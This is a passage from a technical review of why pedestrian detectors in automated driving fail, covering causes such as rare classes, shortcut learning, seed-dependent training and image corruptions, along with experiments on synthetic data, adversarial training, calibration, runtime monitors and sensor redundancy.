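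*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) examines a milder form of the problem. Recht and colleagues collected new test images for two standard benchmarks and tried to follow the original procedure closely. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15% on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14% on ImageNet. Each point gained on the old test corresponded to more than one point on the new, whereas recent gains should have shrunk on the new images if researchers had tuned their models to the old ones over the years. Recht and colleagues concluded that the models did not generalize to the new images, which were slightly harder.

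Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues directly tested the effect of rarity in driving data. The rarest class in their KITTI sample was "person sitting", with an average precision of 22.9, compared with 66.0 for cars. They cut out the seated people and trams, enlarged them and pasted them side by side into 18 new training images. This increased the frequency of these two classes by about 300% and of common classes by at most 3%. Average precision for seated people rose by 4.9 points.

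For comparison, they repeated whole images that contained rare objects. Because such images also contain many cars, common classes became up to 10% more frequent, and rare classes became only about 200% more frequent. The score for seated people rose by just 1.3 points. The detector apparently needed more seated people relative to everything else, although the enlargement in the first method may also have helped.

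Even after the improvement, the detector did less than half as well on seated people as on cars, so rarity was only part of the problem. The detector also scored 60.1 on trucks and only 36.8 on standing or walking pedestrians, although trucks were rarer in the sample. Trucks are large and rigid, whereas pedestrians are small and change shape as they move. A developer who used the number of examples per class to predict where the detector would fail would wrongly expect it to do worse on trucks than on pedestrians.

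More everyday data does not reliably fill such gaps. *M⁴World* (2026) describes perception models that keep improving on common cases as companies collect thousands of hours of driving a day, but still struggle with rare ones, such as a truck hauling trees. Adding synthetic clips of such trucks to the training data improved recall on them and left performance on ordinary scenes about the same. Because the change targeted a single case, the result supports the view that missing examples were the cause. It is less clear how much a larger model would help with the same number of rare examples.

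### Spurious correlations

A spurious correlation is a pattern that accompanies the right answer in the training data without being a reason for it. Training reinforces any pattern that lowers the error, so if most pedestrians in the training images use zebra crossings, a detector can learn to respond to white stripes and may then miss people who cross elsewhere. Geirhos and colleagues called this shortcut learning in 2020.

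Researchers can expose a shortcut by breaking the correlation it relies on at test time. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) uses photographs of land and water birds against the wrong background, and a version of CIFAR-10 in which each class has its own colour tint. Ordinary models often attended to the background, while models trained with language guidance did so less.

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested whether larger models still have the problem, using 194 public models trained on pairs of images and captions, as OpenAI's CLIP was. One of its tests, UrbanCars, uses composite pictures that each show a city car or a country car on a city or country background, next to a city object such as a traffic light or a country object such as a cow. This gives eight combinations, and a model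 is scored by its accuracy on its worst one. To do well, a model has to recognise a pickup truck as a country car even between city buildings and beside a traffic light.

The researchers then picked out 26 comparisons in which only the size of the image model differed. In 25 of them, the larger model did better on ImageNet, a general recognition test, by 2.6 points on average. On UrbanCars, accuracy on the worst combination fell by 4.2 points on average, but individual results varied widely, with 12 gains and 13 losses. In one model family, moving from the smallest to the middle size lowered this accuracy from 82.4% to 34.4%. On CelebA, which has a single misleading feature, the average change was −0.6 points.

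This seems to be because greater size made the models better at using context, which helps only when the context is right. Larger models tended to be more accurate when the background and object agreed with the car (a rank correlation of 0.52 between size and accuracy), but the correlation was only 0.16 when both conflicted with it.

Training data mattered more. Models trained on one carefully filtered dataset averaged 78.7%, against 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the whole difference to filtering, but the averages cover different kinds of model, so some of the gap may come from architecture. Filtering probably does help, because models trained on larger and filtered datasets also tended to do better in comparisons where only the training data varied.

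Models that answer questions about images have the same weakness. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 of them on 124 misleading patterns found in real images, and even the most advanced models often relied on these patterns.

Pedestrian detectors may use a part of the body as a shortcut. Burton and colleagues found in 2019 that a small network responded strongly to legs. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) compares the miss rates of several specialised pedestrian detectors according to which joints are hidden. At the lower of its thresholds, the miss rate was on average 21.1 percentage points higher when a lower-body joint was hidden, compared with 12.2 for the upper body and 4.7 for the head. The detectors also missed more people who stood with their legs together, as people do when they wait at a kerb. These comparisons are between different people, and those with hidden legs may also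 differ from the others in distance and lighting. The pattern is still consistent with detectors that depend heavily on legs.

### Training that leaves the behaviour undetermined

A large network has far more weights than the training data can determine. Many different settings of these weights fit the data equally well and get similar test scores, but they disagree on individual inputs. The random seed used to start training partly determines which setting a developer gets. Researchers call this underspecification. It differs from a specification insufficiency because training can leave behaviour undetermined even when the requirements are complete.

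D'Amour and colleagues (2020) did much to establish the term. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) reports that their work and related studies revealed the consequences in medical imaging, language and clinical prediction through stress tests, which examine a model beyond its ordinary test score.

Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, isolated the effect of the random seed on predictions from medical images. For each of 20 combinations of dataset and architecture, they trained all layers of an ImageNet-pretrained network 50 times, changing only the random starting weights of the last layer. They counted an image as unstable if the 50 models did not all give the same prediction. Only 1.2% of blood-cell images were unstable with one architecture, but half of the breast ultrasound images were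 unstable with another.

An image counts as unstable if even one of the 50 models disagrees with the rest, so two models picked at random would disagree on far fewer than half of the images. But a hospital uses one model, and for patients with unstable images, the answer could have been different if training had started from other random numbers.

Choosing the model with the best score did not solve the problem. Models that did well on the validation images, which developers use to choose between models, often did worse than others on the test images. Accuracies differed by up to 16% within one group of 50, yet a statistical test distinguished only two of the 1,000 models from the best in their group. This doesn't prove the models were equally good, because a small test set cannot detect even a substantial difference. The top score may also be due to chance.

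Lockfisch and colleagues also compared a network with 5.3 million weights to a relative with 19.5 million.

| Dataset | Accuracy, smaller network | Accuracy, larger network | Change in share of stable images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 99.0% | 99.1% | −0.6 points |
| Abdominal CT | 95.2% | 95.9% | −0.6 points |
| X-ray | 83.0% | 82.8% | +0.1 points |
| Optical coherence tomography | 86.7% | 91.1% | +9.9 points |
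| Breast ultrasound | 84.7% | 89.1% | +12.8 points |

The larger network gave more stable answers where it was clearly more accurate, and otherwise made little difference to overall stability. For abdominal CT, the share of stable images barely changed, although 5.4% of the images switched between stable and unstable. Both networks are tiny by current standards, so the table is weak evidence about the largest pretrained models.

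Driving papers differ on how much results vary between training runs. *PRISM* (2026) reports so much variation in collision rate that it relies mainly on another measure, the distance between the planned path and the one a human drove. In *CLOVER* (2026), three seeds of a driving planner differed by less than 0.02 points on the NAVSIM driving benchmark. These findings are compatible because an average over thousands of scenes can stay the same while the outcomes of individual scenes change, and collisions are rare enough that a few more or fewer shift the rate noticeably. In *MOVER* (2026), one trained model hit a pedestrian on one of 220 simulated routes, which is too little data to tell whether another seed would be safer for pedestrians.

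### Small changes in the input

A network turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and bases its output on that list. Noise, blur or a change in brightness shifts the embedding. If the embedding lies close to a boundary between two answers, a small shift is enough to change the output. Deliberate attacks can cause such shifts, and so can ordinary weather and camera effects. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) describes a standard test set from Hendrycks and Dietterich that contains 75 such image corruptions.

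This cause is the simplest to isolate, because researchers can compare an image with an altered copy of itself. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, did so for six large pretrained models from OpenAI and Meta. They altered each image in nine ways, including fog, frost, blur and the compression used to store photographs, each at several strengths. One of their measures is

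R = (1 − c) / 2,

where c is the lowest cosine similarity between the embeddings of any two versions of the image. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, so R is 0 if the alterations have no effect and increases as the embeddings spread apart. If the two most different versions have a similarity of 0.8, for example, R is 0.1.

The embeddings often spread considerably. A blur that imitates frosted glass lowered the accuracy of an ImageNet classifier built on one of these models by 9.4%. Average accuracy fell roughly linearly as R increased, so R is useful for predicting errors.

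Liu and colleagues found that transformers, the design behind most current large models, were more robust to all nine alterations than older convolutional networks of similar size and with the same kind of pretraining. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested corruptions typical of particular fields of use and found that the larger transformers were the most robust overall. Greater size therefore appears to help with blur and noise, even though it did not help with misleading backgrounds. The weakness is smaller but still present, so a vehicle maker who adopts a large pretrained model still needs to test it behind a dirty lens.

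### Why one missed pedestrian fits several causes

Suppose a detector misses a woman sitting on a low wall at dusk, with a parked car hiding her legs. The annotators may have skipped seated people. The training images may have included too few seated people. The detector may depend on seeing legs. It might also have detected her if it had been trained with a different random seed, or if the exposure had been slightly brighter. All five explanations can be true at once.

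When a system fails to register a pedestrian, it may not be clear that the detector missed them. *GateTrace* (2026) examines a system that detects when people in a crowd cross a line in a video, and traces 65 or 66 missed crossings of barely visible people to the step where they were lost. In 20 cases, the researchers could not link any box to the person, which could have resulted from a missed detection, an inaccurate box or confusion with a neighbour. In 23 cases, boxes existed, but the tracks built from them showed no crossing. In 13, a later depth check rejected a crossing that the system had found. A log that recorded only "pedestrian missed" would not have distinguished these cases.

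Root causes are also hard to isolate because the conditions in which detectors fail tend to occur together. In *Occlusion for Free* (2026), a detector missed 27% of pedestrians who were largely hidden and 3% of those in full view. The hidden pedestrians were also farther away, at 16.9 metres on average compared with 13.2, so distance could explain some of the difference in misses. Comparing hidden and visible pedestrians at the same distance would test this. The paper makes that comparison for its own method of recognising hidden pedestrians, which worked almost equally well within each band of distance and so was not simply picking out people who were far away. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) sorts hidden pedestrians by whether objects or other people cover them, and needs an extra category for those covered by both.

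The choice of statistic also affects which differences between detectors are visible. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) uses two measures to relate missed pedestrians to factors such as distance and visibility. The first captures only relationships that consistently rise or consistently fall, while the second also captures those that rise and then fall. One lidar detector appeared less sensitive to occlusion than two others, but only by the second measure.

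Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, searched for groups of pedestrians on whom published models do badly. They first removed pedestrians who appeared small in the image, because size would otherwise have dominated the results. One detector failed on 5.7% of the remaining pedestrians and on an estimated 22.1% of those in its weakest group, which made up about a seventh of the total. Occlusion, skin colour and clothing colour recurred in the descriptions of weak groups for two of the three models.

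Developers can use such a result to decide where to look, but it does not establish that dark clothing causes misses. Many of the images showed night scenes, where dark clothing has little contrast with the background. The descriptions are also uncertain because CLIP assigned them. When people checked a sample from one dataset, only 55% of the pedestrians CLIP had labelled as dark-skinned fitted the label. Gannamaneni and colleagues corrected for such errors statistically and acknowledge that separating correlation from causation needs further analysis.

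A simulator makes that analysis easier. For *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals* (2023), researchers generated 7,394 street images in CARLA and recorded each pedestrian's distance, visible fraction, size in pixels and 3D model. An analyst can then look for two pedestrians who differ only in the property in question. The conclusion holds for simulated pedestrians and still has to be checked on real ones.

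### Changing one factor at a time

For the woman on the wall, the developers could run a separate experiment for each explanation.

| Possible cause | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Remove training images with unlabelled seated people, then retrain | The new models find her |
| Rare case | Add correctly labelled images of seated people, then retrain | The new models find her |
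| Spurious correlation | Edit the test image so that her legs are visible | The old model finds her |
| Underspecification | Retrain with other seeds | Some models find her and others do not |
| Small input changes | Vary the brightness or blur slightly | The detection comes and goes |

The change in the first row is to remove the images rather than add the missing boxes, because removal corrects the labels without adding any examples. Adding the boxes would both correct the labels and supply new examples of seated people, so an improvement would be consistent with either cause. In the third row, revealing her legs exposes more of her overall, so the developers should also try uncovering an equal area of her upper body.

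Each retraining also needs to be repeated with several seeds. If the developers retrain only once and the new model detects the person the old one missed, the improvement may be due to the random seed rather than the change they made. All 50 medical models got some of the same images wrong. When all seeds fail on the same input, the cause is probably something the models share, such as the data or the architecture.

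Causes can also interact, and then a single experiment can't establish a fixed share for each. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues trained a detector on a small part of BDD100K, another driving dataset, after shifting and resizing some of the boxes. Correcting the boxes alone lowered the score for riders, a rare class, by 2.1 points from 6.2. Correcting them and adding collages of rare objects raised it by 2.3 points. These scores are very low, so the direction of each change matters more than its exact size. A team that had tried only the correction might have concluded that the box errors were harmless.

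*CriticalScenes* (2026) reports an intervention of this kind on a complete driving system, SparseDrive, which chooses its path from a fixed set of candidate shapes. Researchers tested whether training on generated scenes of dangerous encounters would reduce collisions. Because the retrained version also had more candidates, 27 instead of 18, they tested the larger set without the new training too, with 2,000 simulated runs for each version. The original system collided in 52.7% of runs, the version with only more candidates in 57.0%, and the version with more candidates and the new scenes in 28.2%. The extra candidates alone did not help, so the improvement depended on the scenes that had been missing from the training data.

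The same scenes helped another system, UniAD, far less, lowering its collision rate only from 66.7% to 65.2%. A gap in the data may explain many of one system's collisions but few of another's, even on the same test.

The researchers also asked whether SparseDrive had become better at detecting the other road user or better at reacting. Recall for that road user rose only from 93.5% to 96.7%, and they conclude that better perception cannot explain the improvement. They are probably right, but the share of missed detections fell by about half, as did the collision rate. If the misses had clustered at the critical moments, they could have caused many of the collisions. Running both versions with the true positions of all road users would show how much of the difference comes from planning alone.

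## Experiments on measures during development and operation

The generated scenes that nearly halved SparseDrive's collisions hardly helped UniAD, so a measure that fits a known cause can still fail in a particular system. Developers have to test whether a measure reduces the weakness they targeted. Most published experiments concentrate on this benefit, but developers also need to know what the measure makes worse and whether the benefit holds when the weather, camera or street changes.

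The main drawback of measures that act while the vehicle drives is false alarms. A monitor that raised an alarm on every frame would catch every missed pedestrian, but the vehicle could not operate.

### Targeted data collection

Developers who lack examples of a rare case can collect them deliberately. *From Big Data to Fast Data* (2026) describes a closed loop in which the trained system's behaviour determines what the vehicles record next, in contrast to the older practice of recording everything and sorting it later. Developers can also search the recordings they already have, but testing the search tools also requires rare examples. People spent eight months labelling more than 513,000 boxes in 90 rare categories for *SearchAD* (2026), a collection built to test such tools.

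Tsujimoto (2025), in *Concept-based Explainable Data Mining with VLM for 3D Detection*, tested whether such a search improves detection. A detector cut objects out of more than 40,000 images, and two statistical methods picked out those that looked unusual. A vision-language model then described each of these, and a program selected the scenes whose descriptions matched the objects the developer wanted, here bicycles and motorcycles. Tsujimoto trained the same lidar detector on different selections from nuScenes, a public dataset of driving scenes. The table gives average precision out of 100.

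| Training data | Bicycles | Motorcycles | Buses | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 20% | 7.5 | 31.1 | 59.7 | 73.2 |
| Random 10% plus 10% with unusual objects of any kind | 7.8 | 31.2 | 59.9 | 73.0 |
| Random 10% plus 10% with bicycles and motorcycles | 11.2 | 34.6 | 58.1 | 72.9 |
| All data | 37.4 | 55.3 | 66.2 | 83.6 |

The middle two rows differ only in what the program searched for. Selecting scenes with unusual objects in general barely changed the score for bicycles, while searching for bicycles by name raised it by half. The score for buses fell by 1.6 points, presumably because the selected scenes displaced others that contained buses. The 0.3-point drop for pedestrians is small enough to be due to chance.

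With all the data (last row), the detector scored more than three times as high on bicycles as with the targeted fifth. Targeting therefore makes better use of a limited labelling budget but is no substitute for more labelled data. It also requires someone who knows what to look for and a search model that can recognise it. The test scenes came from the same dataset as the training scenes, so the experiment does not show whether the gain would carry over to another city or another lidar.

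### Synthetic images

Where recordings contain too few examples, developers can generate more. *SynthDrive* (2025) added about 20% synthetic data to real driving data, which raised a detector's score for motorcycles by 4.0%. In a separate test with warning tripods and folding signs, recall rose by 4.0%. *4D-RaDiff* (2025) generated radar data and found clear gains for pedestrians and bicycles but only small ones for cars, which were already common. Synthetic objects alone worked slightly worse than real ones, and a mixture worked best.

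Generated data must resemble what the vehicle's sensors record. According to *Adversarial Appearance Learning in Augmented Cityscapes for Pedestrian Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2025), models trained only on synthetic data do far worse on real images than models trained on real ones. The paper's method therefore inserts virtual pedestrians into photographs of real streets and adapts them to the lighting. *RareBoost3D* (2025) reports that simulated lidar scans brought gains of 3 to 10% on rare classes, but two competing methods did better on bicycles and motorcycles. The paper also notes that simulated surroundings usually lack the fine texture of real ones.

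These papers mostly present a new generator and its successes. *Synthetic Augmentation for Data-Scarce Object Detection* (Félix, Dehban and Ventura, 2026) instead tests one method on six unrelated datasets. The researchers took 200 real images from each dataset and used an image generator to repaint selected objects inside their original scenes, so the existing labels still applied. They then added 50, 100 or 200 repainted images to the real ones and trained a detector three times for each amount.

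They picked the best amount for each dataset using validation images. On separate test images, the score then rose for four datasets and fell for two. The largest gain was 10.2 points, on medical scans, and the largest loss was on road traffic, from 44.8 to 42.0. Every amount they tried had already lowered the road-traffic score in validation, by 1.5 to 6.1 points.

A developer would like to predict such a loss without retraining. The obvious shortcuts did not work:

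- Discarding generated images that failed technical checks improved the score in only 7 of 18 comparisons.
- None of the usual measures of image quality reliably tracked the change in the detector's score.
- Directing the generator towards classes on which the detector was weak produced the smallest average gain of four strategies, and choosing objects at random produced the largest.

The apparent contradiction between the last result and Tsujimoto's may come from the different data the two experiments added. Tsujimoto's search added new scenes with new bicycles. Repainting an object leaves its position, size and background unchanged, so it may add little of what the detector lacked.

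Synthetic images do not always cause a loss on the road-traffic dataset. Félix and colleagues quote a gain of 21.3 points on it with 500 synthetic images from another generator, tested under a different protocol. A manufacturer therefore can't rely on a published gain and has to measure the effect on its own detector with real test images.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is meant to reduce a model's sensitivity to small changes in the input. For each training image, the program searches for a slight alteration that makes the model fail, then trains the model to give the right answer on the altered image. This makes the model more resistant to deliberate attacks but less accurate on ordinary images.

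Papers on the method often leave out how much accuracy it loses on unaltered images, because they do not report how the same model performs without it. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) makes this comparison for 186 published image classifiers. Thirty of them were trained to resist attacks that change each colour value in an ImageNet photograph by at most 4 steps out of 255. On average, they classified 46.7% of the attacked images correctly, whereas ordinary models get almost none right under attacks of this strength. On unaltered images, they were 8.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary models with the same architecture.

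*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) summarises a common explanation in which some image patterns help to predict the right answer but change under tiny alterations. An ordinary model uses these patterns and gains accuracy, while a hardened model learns to do without them.

The protection also weakens as the alterations grow. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026), a small hardened network classified 92.1% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 80.4% when an attacker could change colour values by 2 steps, 66.7% at 4 steps and 43.5% at 8. Training against stronger attacks does not easily solve this problem. In one comparison in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025), it lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 82.1% to 77.6% and raised accuracy under attack only from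 50.7% to 50.9%.

These figures all come from image classification, so the loss for a pedestrian detector could be larger or smaller. A vehicle processes ordinary images all day and may never encounter an attack, so losing several points on ordinary images would not be worthwhile unless the safety analysis identifies attacks as a realistic danger. Combining a hardened model with an ordinary one is one way to reduce the loss. In Bunzel's largest group of classifiers, a hybrid of this kind came closest to the best ordinary model but was still 4.3 points behind.

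### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides a model's raw outputs by one number to correct its confidence scores. Guo and colleagues popularized it in 2017 after finding that deep networks are systematically overconfident, as *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes* (2026) recounts. The usual metric is the expected calibration error, the average gap between reported confidence and accuracy.

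The correction works well on data similar to the training data and requires almost no computation. In *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025), it reduced the calibration error of a standard network on CIFAR-10 from 4.16% to 1.14%.

Temperature scaling can still harm a system that uses fixed confidence thresholds. *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection* (2026) applied it to a drone detector whose scores were already well calibrated, and the calibration error rose slightly, from 0.051 to 0.058. The software that tracks drones from frame to frame ignored detections with a confidence below 0.3, and the new temperature changed which detections exceeded that limit. The tracking score fell from 64.3 to 62.2. A team that recalibrates a pedestrian detector therefore has to choose its braking threshold again.

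Changed conditions are a more serious problem, because developers choose the temperature once, on data they already have. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites a finding by Ovadia and colleagues that calibration gets worse when the data change, even where accuracy partly holds up. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested temperature scaling on models that interpret satellite images. Under heavy simulated cloud, one group of models had an average calibration error of 0.400 without scaling and 0.403 with it, because the temperature had been chosen on clear images.

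*Query2Uncertainty* (2026) adjusts a detector's confidence for each input according to how common similar internal representations were in reference data. On driving scenes with ten kinds of camera and lidar corruption, the adjusted confidence was better calibrated than with the classic corrections that developers fit once after training.

### Uncertainty estimates as alarms

During operation, a vehicle could treat low confidence as a warning and slow down. Engineers can estimate confidence from the detector's own score, from the disagreement within an ensemble of models, or by training one model to estimate how much evidence supports its answer. How well such a warning works depends on whether wrong outputs receive higher uncertainty than correct ones. A common measure is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong output has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one, which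 is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

The drone study tested an evidence-based estimate and obtained 0.960 over all detections, but only 0.714 when the researchers cut out each detected object and assessed it on its own. An estimate that looks excellent across a whole scene may thus be much less useful for deciding about one object. *Beyond Accuracy* found that ensembles only partly corrected overconfidence under changed conditions, although they multiplied the required computation by the number of models. It also found that deferring uncertain cases cannot remove errors the model makes with high confidence.

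Confidence scores have a more basic limitation for missed pedestrians, because each score belongs to a bounding box and a detector that misses a pedestrian may produce no box.

Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, tested an alarm based on low confidence for a lidar detector on nuScenes. The alarm was meant to flag frames in which the detector missed at least one road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide in front of the vehicle. It ranked these frames worse than chance, at 0.436. With the threshold that had worked best on validation data, it flagged 98% of the frames with a miss but also 99% of the others. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest that frames with a miss tend to contain more objects, so at least one detected object is likely to have a high confidence score.

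### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

Out-of-distribution detection checks the input instead. A monitor learns what the training images look like and rejects any input that differs too much from them. Its designers assume that the model is reliable on familiar inputs and unreliable on unfamiliar ones.

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) showed that a monitor that rejects unusual inputs can discard correct answers and accept wrong ones, because a model can be right on an unusual input and wrong on an ordinary one. They call any input on which the model is wrong "out of model scope", whether or not it is unusual.

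In one of their examples, a network classified 93.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, and 80.4% of the same images after the researchers brightened them. Suppose a monitor receives 1,000 images of each kind and recognises the brightened ones perfectly.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ordinary images, all accepted | 937 | 63 |
| 1,000 brightened images, all rejected | 804 | 196 |

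This monitor detects unusual images perfectly, but it detects 196 of the model's 259 errors (76%), and four out of five of its alarms are for images that the model got right. Better recognition of bright images would not change these numbers.

Guérin and colleagues simulated a monitor that detects unusual data perfectly, using 27 kinds of unusual data and two network designs. Even when the unusual images showed classes the network had never learned, so that every answer to them was wrong, the monitor missed more than 7% of all errors in most cases. It did worse with altered images and attacks. They also compared six real monitors and found that their ranking depended on the test, so the best monitor at detecting unusual data was not necessarily the best at detecting errors.

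*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) confirms the problem for the detection of people. The study adapted three established out-of-distribution methods to a YOLO detector and tested whether they could identify images in which the detector had missed somebody. On ordinary photographs, their ranking values were between 0.525 and 0.543, hardly better than guessing. On sketches of people, which look very different from the training photographs, one of the methods was useful. The detector found 24.9% of the people in all sketches and 34.1% of those in the sketches that this method accepted. Out-of-distribution detection can therefore help when inputs differ from the training data, but it does little about misses in everyday scenes.

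*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) explains that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance makes a similar distinction between monitoring the input, the output and the "situation representation", the model's internal description of the scene. The paper proposes a monitor for the situation representation that checks whether the features on which the landing estimate depends are active inside the network, because an image can look normal and produce a confident estimate while those features are absent. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), also about landing by camera, agrees with Guérin and colleagues in recommending that a monitor be tested on how well it anticipates the errors of the model in use.

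### Monitors that learn from misses

Developers can train the monitor, a second model, on the detector's errors. They run the detector on labelled images, mark those in which it missed a person, and train the monitor to distinguish these images from the rest.

Zimmermann and colleagues built such a monitor for their YOLO detector. It compares the detector's internal activity with the output of DINO, a large vision model with much broader training, and treats a mismatch as a warning. They set the threshold so that the monitor rejected 5% of the images in which the detector had found everyone. The detector found 64.3% of the people in the full set of test photographs and 84.5% of the people in the photographs that the monitor accepted.

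That is a large gain for a low rate of false alarms, but it applies only to the accepted images. The people in the rejected images are still there, so the vehicle has to slow down or use another sensor. Running DINO alongside the detector also adds a good deal of computation.

The benefit was smaller in rain, snow and fog. Recall among accepted images rose only from 66.1% to 71.4%, so the share of people missed fell by 16% instead of 57%. Zimmermann and colleagues kept the threshold they had chosen on ordinary photographs, so the false-alarm rate is not guaranteed to stay at 5% when the weather changes.

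The monitor that Yatbaz and colleagues built for lidar needs much less computation. It summarises the detector's internal activity in a few statistics per frame and examines four frames together. Its ranking value was 0.704, well above the 0.436 for low confidence but far below 1. About 15% of the test frames contained a miss. From that share and the published rates, one can calculate what a vehicle would experience in 1,000 frames.

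| Share of frames with a miss that the monitor catches | Share of good frames with a false alarm | Correct alarms per 1,000 frames | False alarms per 1,000 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 76 | 203 |
| 80% | 50% | 122 | 425 |
| 90% | 64% | 137 | 544 |
| 95% | 76% | 145 | 643 |

At the strictest setting, the monitor raises an alarm on almost four frames in five, and only 18% of these alarms are correct. Since 15% of all frames contain a miss, such an alarm adds very little information. At the most lenient setting in the table, 27% of alarms are correct, but the monitor overlooks half of the frames with a miss. The signal is too unreliable to trigger braking, and Yatbaz and colleagues present it as a lightweight supervisory signal, not as a safety mechanism. It might still be good enough to choose which recordings people should label next, where a false alarm takes a minute of somebody's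 time.

The two results are not directly comparable, because one concerns photographs of people and the other lidar scans of road users in a narrow corridor. They do show that a detection rate alone is not enough to judge a monitor, since one that catches 95% of frames with a miss could still be unusable.

### Checks over time

The usual plausibility check over time is a tracker, which keeps a pedestrian's position for a while after the detector loses her.

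*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a scenario with a stopped car ahead. The tracker drops an object after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more misses lead to a crash. At 30 frames per second, such a tracker could bridge about a third of a second of missed detections.

Whether that is enough depends on how misses are spread over time. Misses in consecutive frames are not independent, because the same parked car can hide a pedestrian's legs in every frame and the light does not change between frames. If they were independent, a detector that missed a pedestrian in one frame out of ten would miss her nine times in a row in about one in a billion sequences. The lidar experiment offers some indirect evidence that misses persist. A version of the monitor that predicted misses 1.5 seconds ahead ranked frames almost as well as one that judged the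 current frame (0.687 against 0.692). Yatbaz and colleagues mention persistent errors as a possible reason.

The experiment also measured how much a monitor improves when it uses several frames instead of one. With one frame, a monitor that caught 95% of the frames with a miss also raised false alarms on 82% of the good frames. With four frames, the false alarm rate was 76%. This improvement is too small to make the monitor usable.

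Tracking also prolongs false detections, because a tracker that retains a real pedestrian for nine frames will also retain a shadow that the detector briefly mistook for one. Designers can require several detections before the tracker adds a new object. This removes many false objects, but the vehicle then reacts later to a child who runs out from behind a van.

### Redundant sensors and models

A second, different sensor might detect people the camera misses. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) points out that sensors overlap only partly, so engineers should judge redundancy by the failures it covers rather than the number of sensors. Running two networks side by side is also well established. *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (2020) compared the outputs of two different networks, with "undecided" as the result when they disagreed.

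The failure rates of two detectors can be multiplied only if their misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one detector makes a miss by the other no more likely. In that case, if each detector misses one pedestrian in 100, both should miss the same pedestrian only once in 10,000.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help …?*, give a formula for misses that are not independent. If both detectors have the same small miss rate p, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

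rate at which both miss ≈ p² + ρp.

The correlation is 0 for independent misses and 1 if the detectors always miss the same people. For a small p, the second term quickly outweighs the first. With p = 0.01, the formula gives:

| Correlation ρ | Pedestrians that both miss, per 10,000 | Reduction compared with one detector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100-fold |
| 0.01 | 2 | 50-fold |
| 0.16 | 17 | 6-fold |
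| 0.31 | 32 | 3-fold |

The last two correlations come from real sensors. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera detector and a lidar detector separately over the same nuScenes scenes and recorded which detectors found each of 187,544 objects. The camera missed 57.9% of the pedestrians and the lidar 50.8%. These rates are very high, partly because the count includes distant objects that neither sensor can resolve well. If the misses had been independent, 29.4% of the pedestrians would have been missed by both sensors. The actual share was 37.1%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31.

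Distance explains part of this, because faraway people are harder for every sensor to detect. Among objects of all kinds within 10 metres, both sensors missed 5.2%, compared with an expected 2.9%, and the correlation was about 0.16. Treating either correlation as a constant would be risky. Two much better detectors, each missing one pedestrian in 100, might have a lower correlation, or a higher one if the few people they still miss are hard for any sensor to detect.

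The same counts show that diagnostic coverage can be lower than a sensor's ordinary detection rate. The lidar found 49.2% of all pedestrians but only 35.9% of those the camera had missed. An engineer who used the first figure as the diagnostic coverage would overestimate it by more than a third.

Adding the camera to the lidar is still worthwhile because it reduced the share of missed pedestrians from 50.8% to 37.1%, a larger reduction for pedestrians than any other measure here achieved without rejecting images. The benefit to a vehicle depends on the rule for combining the sensors. If either sensor can trigger braking, the vehicle may also brake for false detections from either one, which Cao and colleagues did not count. If both must agree, false detections become rarer, but the vehicle would have reacted to only 28.4% of the pedestrians in this test. A rule that reports disagreement as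 "undecided" would have given that result for 34.5% of the pedestrians.

A third approach is to learn when to rely on which sensor. Cao and colleagues turned their counts into a map of how reliable each sensor is at each position around the vehicle. Adding this map to four existing camera-lidar systems raised their scores by 0.1 to 1.3 points. The gain was smallest where the system had already learned to adjust how much it relied on each sensor.

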